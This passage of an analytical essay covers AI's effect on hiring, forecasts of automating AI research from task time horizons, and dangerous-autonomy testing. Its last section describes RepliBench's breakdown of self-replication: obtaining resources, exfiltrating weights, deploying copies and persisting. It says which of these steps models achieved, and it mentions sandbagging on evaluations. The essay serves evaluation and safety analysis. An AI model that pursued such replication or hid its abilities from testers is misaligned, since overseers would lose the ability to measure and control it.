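The calculation also assumes that the clerks' remaining work can be combined into fewer jobs. If a clinic has one receptionist and somebody has to be at the desk all week, it saves nothing on wages when AI takes over 40% of the tasks. A hospital with ten receptionists could probably manage with fewer, as long as the visitors don't all arrive at once. So two employers can have workers with the same exposure score and use the same AI, but only the larger one can cut staff.

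### Fewer hires, few layoffs

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described somebody losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

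At one company, an agent now checks whether documents meet the approval rules, and the company has cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. At another, executives use AI to get answers straight from the databases, so the company saw no need to hire junior analysts. Neither company needed an AI that could do everything a reviewer or an analyst does.

The low number of layoffs leaves out some people who lost work. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that nine companies cut back on outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. When a company ends a contract, the contractor's staff may lose their jobs without the company laying anyone off. If the contractor is abroad, those job losses don't appear in American employment figures either.

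The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, quotes a description of one such approach, which was to "shift people's jobs toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish". This supports part of the bundle view, since companies gained most when they regrouped tasks instead of handing a few to AI and leaving the job unchanged. But it also shows that employers can separate the tasks in a bundle when they have a reason to.

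We can't tell from this sample how common any of this is, because the researchers chose the companies for range rather than representativeness, as *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) points out. All of the companies were paying customers of Anthropic, which asked the questions, so the sample excludes businesses that never tried AI or tried it and gave up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how its product appears, although a finding that two-thirds of customers hire less is not purely good publicity.

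Another weakness is that the interviewees had to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI. A manager knows how many clerks left, but can only guess how many more the company would otherwise have needed. Managers may also be more comfortable blaming a hiring freeze on AI than on weak sales. Although the interviews are good evidence of how firms adjust, they are poor evidence of how much of the adjustment AI caused.

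### What happened to junior staff at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring while output per person rose. By August 2026, employees' agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The agents did not necessarily do six times as much useful work, because people had to direct them and read what they produced. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week.

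华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and that the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

The number of junior staff at Anthropic may have grown even though their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff also tripled, say from 100 to 300, the number of juniors doubled from 21 to 42. Anthropic was adding junior staff more slowly than senior staff, but a company that wasn't growing might have had to cut junior jobs to make the same change.

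Researchers have questioned the motives and framing of this study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that it appeared shortly before the company's possible stock-market listing. A story about a few people directing a growing number of agents may appeal to investors. The company is also unusual because it has built its work around its own product.

*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions inside the company, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. If agents could do whole jobs, they would rarely have to wait for people. The company still cut back on junior hiring, because the remaining human work was mostly directing and judging, which it preferred to give to senior staff.

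Anthropic's March 2026 paper on observed exposure found no systematic increase in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, but it did find tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25, as TechInformed reports. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records and also found weaker employment growth among young workers in exposed occupations, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The unemployment and hiring results are compatible because a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer has no previous occupation, so figures on unemployed programmers probably leave that person out.

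Hiring fewer juniors may hurt firms later. Neely notes that junior analysts learn what to question in the results of database queries by writing and defending the queries themselves. The junior job therefore also trains future senior staff, although this appears on no task list. Some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI's drafts together so that the juniors still acquire judgment. Nobody knows yet whether this teaches them as well as writing the drafts would.

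### Measuring exposure through share prices

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, looked for effects across the economy. Firms don't publish how exposed they are to AI agents, so the researchers inferred each firm's exposure from share prices.

They began with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They counted the text in every response that ended with the model calling an outside tool, such as a program or a database. This share was 8.5% in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. For each firm, they then estimated

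r = a + bF + cm + e

where r is the firm's return on the stock market in a given week, F is that week's growth in agent use on OpenRouter, m is the return on the market as a whole, and e is whatever the other terms don't explain. Both returns are measured above the return on a safe investment. The exposure is b. It is high if the firm's shares tend to do better than the market would predict in weeks when agent use grows quickly.

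To check that b was related to agents, the researchers searched firms' later reports to regulators for mentions of AI agents. A firm one standard deviation above the average in exposure was 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention them in the next six months. That is an increase of about a quarter over the average of 5.5%, so b contains some information about agents, but not much.

They compared these exposures with 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed firms. Each extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. They then fixed each firm's exposure at its level just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, in September 2025. Before the release, more exposed firms had advertised about as many jobs as the other firms' advertising would predict. In the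 six months after it, each extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with 4.7% lower growth.

The effect on senior positions was 0.4%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Advertisements for other positions fell by 4.5%, after allowing for exposure to AI in general, and those for jobs requiring less than six years of experience fell by a similar amount. The pattern also held among advertisements for the same occupation at different firms, so it isn't just that the exposed firms recruited for shrinking occupations.

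An effect of this size is easy to overlook in employment figures. If a firm of 1,000 people normally replaces the 200 who leave each year, a 4.7% fall in hiring would mean about 190 hires instead. After a year the firm would have only about 1% fewer employees, even though junior applicants would have had fewer openings.

### Why share prices are indirect evidence

A firm's b depends on what investors believe, and they can have many reasons for buying a share when agent use is growing, such as expecting the firm to save on wages or to sell more to AI companies. Makers of consumer durables had the highest average exposure of any industry, and it isn't obvious why agents should affect their office work more than that of banks. The averages give large companies more weight, so a few famous shares may explain the high figure.

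Each exposure also rests on about 26 weekly returns. For the Claude Code comparison, those weeks came from a period when agents made up 7% to 15% of OpenRouter's monthly traffic. Random error in b would normally make a real connection look weaker, so the true one could be stronger than the estimates. But the error may not be random. Borri and colleagues also measured the growth of agent use separately for models that anyone can download and models that only their developers run. The correlation between the two was only 0.04, and exposure to the downloadable ones barely predicted job advertisements. If b measured exposure to agents in general, one would expect the two to be more alike.

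The comparison shows only how firms differ from each other. If AI caused every firm to advertise 10% fewer jobs, it would show no effect. It would also show an effect if exposed firms lost workers to unexposed ones, even if total hiring stayed the same. The pattern in the data is real but small compared with everything else that affects recruitment, since exposure alone explains less than 1% of the variation in firms' advertising over the six months after the release.

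### Expert tasks or simple ones

A correct count of the tasks AI takes over isn't enough to predict what happens to pay. In *AI, Automation, and Expertise* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Carey distinguish automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it, but an exposure score treats both the same.

Automating half of a job can affect pay and employment differently depending on which half AI takes over. Suppose a medical receptionist spends half the week on routine bookings and half on complicated insurance claims. If AI takes over the bookings, the job becomes more specialized and may pay more, like that of the accounting clerk freed from routine bookkeeping, but the clinic needs fewer receptionists. If AI takes over the claims instead, the receptionist is left with booking appointments, which many more people can do, so the clinic might keep just as many receptionists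 and pay them less.

The companies that Anthropic interviewed seem to include both kinds. The agent that checks documents against rules presumably leaves reviewers with the awkward cases. The AI that writes database queries took over the part of the analyst's work that needed training. The rest needed so little special skill that executives could take it on, and it stopped being a separate job.

Klein Teeselink and Carey studied 39 countries and found a 6.1% fall in job postings, according to Lund and colleagues. That fits the American evidence on hiring, but an average can't show whether the remaining work became more or less expert. That question also requires wage data, which are hard to interpret. Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised pay at exposed firms. But these firms were advertising fewer junior jobs, which tend to be badly paid, so their average pay should have risen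 slightly even if no individual job paid more. A flat average could therefore hide small pay cuts in individual jobs.

### Saved time and the next bottleneck

Science is a useful comparison because laboratories mostly use AI to do more research instead of employing fewer scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. More said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

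AI speeds up computing and analysis more than physical experiments, so ideas now reach the laboratory faster than anyone can test them. Checking AI's output also takes a lot of time. If experiments took up 70% of a project's time and AI made the rest instantaneous, the project would still take 70% as long, and the laboratory could complete at most 43% more projects. Adding up task scores would overstate the gain, as the bundle view predicts. The laboratory therefore has a reason to hire more people who can run experiments.

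A backlog may also grow because, when ideas are easy to generate, scientists write down hypotheses that they would once have dismissed and that nobody needs to test. The survey recorded scientists' impressions of their backlogs, so the growth they reported could include poor ideas as well as good ones.

Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with the survey. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use, and the scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that discovery is still held back by tasks AI may not yet be very good at. The scientists still choose the questions and run the experiments,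 so a test of whole-job competence describes their position fairly well.

### What else could explain the slowdown

This evidence supports adding up tasks more than the radiologist example does. Firms employ fewer people once AI can do a large enough part of the work, even if it can't do the rest. Dominski and Lee (2025), whose work Lund and colleagues describe, scored occupations' exposure to AI against what current models could do and compared the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25. A ten-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. That is a large association, given that the score only counts tasks.

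It also covers a period before agents were in wide use. Technology companies were then cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic, and many of the occupations most exposed to AI are concentrated in those companies. In the later data on agents, Borri and colleagues found that occupational exposure scores did little to predict which firms would advertise fewer jobs, after controlling for other firm characteristics. A firm's ability to separate the tasks, which the scores don't measure, might explain the difference, as might errors in the scores.

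The best evidence for the bundle view is the contrast between senior and junior jobs. Senior staff choose the work, combine its parts and answer for the result, and demand for them has held up at the exposed firms. But firms that are worried about the economy also tend to stop hiring beginners first, so the contrast isn't proof. The business cycle is a much stronger explanation for the national shortage of entry-level jobs than for differences between the firms Borri and colleagues compared, which were in the same industry and similar in size, profits and sensitivity to the stock market.

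The small number of layoffs is the hardest result to interpret. Legal protection probably explains little of it in the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. Cost and caution may explain more, since a company that stops hiring pays no severance and can start again if the AI doesn't work well enough. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that even some layoffs attributed to AI seem to come from a wish to free up cash for AI investment or to undo pandemic hiring.

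Another possibility is that firms are only beginning to use agents, in which case the gap in job advertisements between more and less exposed firms should widen as use grows. In Borri and colleagues' data, agent use on OpenRouter rose thirteenfold between January and June 2026, while the estimated shortfall in advertisements shrank from 7.6% to about 5.4% per standard deviation of exposure. The monthly estimates are imprecise, and exposures from September 2025 may have been out of date by June. Still, the estimates show no sign that hiring falls as agents do more work.

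Some firms may be using AI to grow. SIEPR reports that employment at firms that adopted AI rose by 10% in the two years afterwards, mostly at those that spent the most per employee. AI may not have caused the growth, since growing firms may simply be the ones that can afford to spend. But the office in the first example might keep all ten clerks if its orders grow. Task scores can give a rough idea of how many hours AI could save there, and tests of whole jobs can show whether anybody has to stay, but neither can predict how many orders will come in.

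## What forecasts can take from task results: the case of AI research

Forecasters predicting when a job will be automated usually start from task results, because few other measures of AI go back far enough to extrapolate. AI research is a good job for checking this method because it has test scores, AI companies have begun to publish records of how their own researchers use agents, and METR has estimated how much faster the work as a whole is going. Demand is also less of a complication than in an ordinary office, since an AI company that can do research faster will probably do more of it.

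### From a task length to a date

The usual method has three steps. The forecaster chooses a task length that stands for the job, extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches that length, and adds a correction for what the tests leave out. Let h be today's horizon, H the length that stands for the job, and d the doubling time. If horizons on real work are c times shorter than in tests, then

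wait = d × log₂(cH / h)

Suppose the horizon h is 40 hours in November 2026, in line with reports that recent models can finish tasks that take about a working week. Suppose also that an agent could do the job once it succeeded half the time at a month's work, or 160 hours. Without a correction, the horizon must double twice more.

| How much shorter horizons are on real work | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
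|---|---|---|
| No difference | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| 10 times | June 2028 | December 2029 |
| 100 times | June 2029 | December 2031 |

A tenfold change in the correction equals 3.3 doublings, so a forecaster who is wrong about real work by a factor of ten would be off by a year at the faster rate and almost two years at the slower one. This is why evidence that tests are easier than jobs does little to change the minds of people who trust the trend. But the calculation assumes that the correction stays the same. If models' performance on real work falls further behind their test results as they improve, the wait could be much longer.

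The other choices matter about as much. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens horizons by a factor of four to six, which delays the forecast date by seven to nine months at the faster rate. Requiring a year's work instead of a month's delays it by thirteen months.

Nobody has a good argument for using any particular task length as a milestone. A researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), chose a horizon of 40 hours and guessed that it was five doublings away, or 20 months at the researcher's assumed rate of four months per doubling. The paper appeared in March 2026, and models reached about 40 hours by November. Another interviewee preferred a milestone that didn't depend on task length, which was for an AI to propose a new training method and show that it works on a large model.

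Cotra suggests that the required task length may be shorter than it seems, because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Dividing the steps of debugging one failing test among several workers wouldn't help, but a month-long project is easier to split, and a project that takes several people years nearly always has to be divided. If this holds, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some managing the others. The decomposition assumption would then fail for hour-long tasks but become more accurate as tasks got longer.

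Cotra doubts that this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs the overall picture might itself be a two-month task. The difficult part of the job would then still be one long task, and a forecaster who uses 80 hours would predict too early a date.

### What OpenAI's records show

Workplace records avoid some of this guesswork, because they cover tasks that researchers actually wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents completed the company's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

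| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not come only from better agents. For example, if monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and serving code the rest, the overall success rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to half, the rate would be 52%, even if the agents had not improved at either. But if researchers hand over harder problems as they come to trust the agents, the rise would understate the agents' improvement.

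An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), sorts AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, the agents' work increased in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text they produced. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

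In that report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is about tasks, while the company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is closer to a whole job, although the system would still work under human supervision. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the bottlenecks. Consistent with the product rule, it also observes that a failure at any stage of its own work can hold up the whole process.

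### Why test horizons look so much longer

The records seem to contradict the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) derived horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data and compared them with the horizons expected of the same models on METR's tests, both at an 80% success rate. The expected horizons were based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They were 33 times as long as the horizons from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

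Naam also compares the company records with the best models available on 1 September, whose estimated 80% horizon on tests was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are larger partly because they compare different models, so the ratios of 33 and 41 better measure the difference between tests and work.

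Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones, which fits METR's results on messiness. But the two kinds of horizon differ in at least three other ways.

METR and OpenAI may not measure human time the same way. METR's times are for newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found between contractors and maintainers would by itself reduce the 33 to about 2 to 7. OpenAI describes the estimates only as the time a person would need, so this may explain most of the gap or none of it.

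Another difference is that agents get no human help during METR's tests. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, but also to try a better idea or get the result sooner. Some tasks that an agent would have completed alone therefore don't count as unaided successes.

Finally, some tasks in real work will fail however short they are, because the data are missing or the idea was wrong. Evaluators try to remove such tasks from tests. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon of the hypothetical agent described earlier would fall from ten hours to 6.6, and its 80% horizon would fall from two hours to 24 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. An 80% standard therefore makes the gap between tests and work look especially large.

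The gap is smaller at 50%. Fitting METR's formula to the four percentages in the table above, using the geometric midpoint of each range of lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October. A test horizon of a working week is 18 times as long, which is at the top of the range that unfamiliarity with a project could explain. The factor of 33 doesn't show that agents are 33 times worse at real work than at tests, though Naam is right that a company can't hand an agent a week's work and expect to get it back finished.

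Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing, matters more for forecasts, because it would mean that the correction isn't constant. Here the choice of success rate changes the answer completely:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | A month's work at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | 2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

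These figures come from fitting a curve to only two success rates per month. The 80% row is especially uncertain because neither range of lengths came close to 80% success. Still, it is consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly. A discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, similarly noted that the 80% horizon in METR's test results had recently fallen behind the 50% horizon, after the two had grown together for years.

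Which row matters depends on how much harm a failure does. If a researcher can quickly see that an experiment has failed and run it again, a 50% success rate may be good enough. Even 80% would be far too low for the code of a large training run, where an error could go unnoticed. Research involves both kinds of work, so agents could be taking over much of it by 2029 while people still have to check some of it for another decade.

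### Measuring the speed of the whole job

A forecaster could avoid converting task lengths by measuring how much faster people work with AI. METR tried this in 2025 with a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the models of early 2025 slowed the developers down, but METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested that newer models made developers materially faster.

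By then the method had stopped working. A trial of this kind needs some tasks that developers do without AI, and many developers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes each but doesn't speed up the other six, the true saving is 30%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Many developers had also started running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer showed how much they were getting done.

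Asking people is easier but not very reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that faster inputs to research need not produce faster results, because more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

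METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to measuring the whole job. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its researchers. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

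The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

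Part of the rise could be a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a sudden improvement with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. This matters for forecasts because a company may not be able to repeat the jump.

Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's estimate therefore deserves more weight than the public chart alone would justify, but less than a result that outsiders could check. The estimate also calls for caution because, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and METR had no decisive evidence on this point.

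Google assesses its own research differently. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. Anthropic may be ahead, or the two companies may mean different things by significant acceleration.

### Twice the progress, ten times the labour

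If METR is right, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast.

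Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (E). In the simple model that Cotra uses, both matter equally:

rate of improvement in algorithms ∝ √(L × E)

If E stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so the labour needed to maintain the faster pace keeps rising. Cotra estimates about ten times as much, though a much higher or lower figure is also plausible. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as twelve, but METR put little weight on these.

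In this example, a forecaster who assumed that progress speeds up as much as researchers do would therefore be wrong by a factor of five. AI that makes researchers faster doesn't remove the bottleneck in computing power.

A tenfold gain would also mean that at most a tenth of researchers' earlier work still takes them as long as before. Measured in hours, AI would have taken over most of the job. Yet METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training models, although researchers had seen signs that this might come soon. Both could be true if people now spend their time on choosing and checking while agents do nearly everything else. The tenfold figure may also be too high, since it depends on METR's uncertain estimate and a very simple model.

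### Forecasts of 2027 and of 2040

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This definition is about competence at a whole job, and it doesn't require the AI to work the way a person does or to be better at every task. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

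The group's forecast no longer depends on choosing a task length. One method projects the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth doing, forward and gives July or September 2027. Another does the same with staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. A third uses Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated different research tasks and gives late 2027. The group's full model of AI progress gives February 2027 using only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and a later date if those futures must also match the smaller speed-up of the previous May.

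Most of these methods use METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If those sources are wrong, several of the dates will be wrong together. The full model had also given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers, so the futures that match it are a small and unusual part of what the model predicted. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Their argument is still quite persuasive, because the speed-up they infer is already large and it requires only a year or so of further progress.

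At the other end, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Full automation requires much more than automated AI research, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 comes from forecasting different things. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability driven by AI improving AI) that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

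A fixed correction for what tests omit can't plausibly delay full automation until around 2040. In the example at the start of this section, horizons on real work would have to be more than ten trillion times shorter than in tests, or over two million times shorter at the slower doubling time. Anyone who expects full automation around 2040 therefore has to believe either that the trend will slow sharply or that part of the work doesn't follow the trend at all.

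Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan come close to the second view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's results on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects society. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests of judgment in November and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

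This is a serious objection to forecasts that only extend test scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out generating research ideas and choosing between them. A trend in one part of a job is weak evidence about another part that improves at its own rate. But the objection rules out an early date only if open-ended work is a firm bottleneck. If METR's estimate is correct, progress on verifiable tasks has already doubled while people still make most of the important choices. Whether that is enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher depends on how quickly AI's judgment improves, and there is much less data on that.

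### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly agents would improve. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 24-hour horizon, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. Reports in November put the horizon at a working week, which is between the two medians, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

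Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were further off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that progress in the next few years could fit six years of advances into two, a threefold speed-up, and superforecasters, generalists with strong records, gave 8%. METR's estimate makes 8% look low, but it doesn't settle the question because it covers only one company and a speed-up of about two times.

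*AI 2027* overestimated how fast agents would improve on tests and underestimated how much they would speed up research. In mid-2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter noted that one of the *AI 2027* curves reached four hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached only a little over an hour. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI now speeds up research by 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

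*METR Time Horizons* made a similar mistake in converting time horizons into research speed. It expected growth in horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027. It estimated that if growth continued, horizons would reach about six months of work in early 2028, which would probably be enough to double the speed of AI research inside companies. METR's report dates that doubling to October 2026, when the best published horizons were about a week, roughly a twenty-fifth of the six months estimated. Forecasters who wait for agents to complete very long tasks on their own may therefore miss when agents start to change the speed of the job, with people choosing and checking the work.

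## What this means for measuring dangerous autonomy

AI developers and government testers also split work into tasks when they judge whether a model is dangerous. Dangerous autonomy is an AI system's ability to carry out, without human help, a course of action that could cause severe harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Testers can't let such harm happen, so they list the abilities it would require and test those in a sandbox.

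### The parts of self-replication

RepliBench, a test from AISI, applies this method to the fear that a model could copy itself from computer to computer beyond anyone's control. AISI divides this outcome into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on other computers, and keeping them running for long periods. The test has 86 tasks in 20 families. It simulates outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, where possible.

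In the first results, from early 2025, five leading models could set up cloud computers, copy model weights out of systems with simple security, and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to pass at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. AISI concluded that none of the five was a credible threat, but that they were improving quickly.

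In the third quarter of 2025, AISI tested five newer models and found that several of the abilities were improving, though only in controlled, simplified environments. These seem to be the newest results AISI has published. Agents can now complete far longer tasks, so the RepliBench scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what models can do today.

AISI concludes that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could carry out the whole replication process.

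### What a failure rules out

The first inference is on firm logical ground. If an outcome needs every one of n components, and pᵢ is the chance of achieving component i, then

P(whole) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

A test that looks for one impossible step works whether or not the components fail together. It also works if the list leaves out half of what the outcome requires, because a missing requirement can only lower the true chance of the outcome. An exposure score, by contrast, goes wrong when its task list is incomplete or its tasks depend on one another.

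The inference depends on the test drawing out everything the model can do. In the October 2024 entry of its safety policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Outsiders may also put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the tester did, so Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where the company doesn't expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than it does.

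A model might also do worse in a test than it would in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. If testers can't overcome this, OpenAI's policy is to assume a conservative upper limit for what the model can do.

The failed component must also be necessary. A model that can't pass an identity check can't open certain accounts alone, but an accomplice could open them for it. The failure would still be evidence against unaided replication, but much weaker evidence about whether the model and an accomplice could do the same harm.

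Finally, a few failures are only weak evidence that a model can't do a component of a job. If it fails ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After a hundred straight failures the limit is about 3%, but a model with a 3% success rate would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next hundred attempts.

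Ruling out danger gets harder as models improve, because testers run out of tasks that models can't do. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

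OpenAI went through the same change in cybersecurity within weeks. In the summer of 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in its Astra model. On 1 September, after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, a first for the company.

### What success on every part leaves open

A model that achieves each of four components 90% of the time could achieve all four together as little as 60% of the time, if the failures fall on different occasions. If the list lacks something essential, the model's chance of doing the whole job could be zero. A tester who has only the component scores can't tell which case applies.

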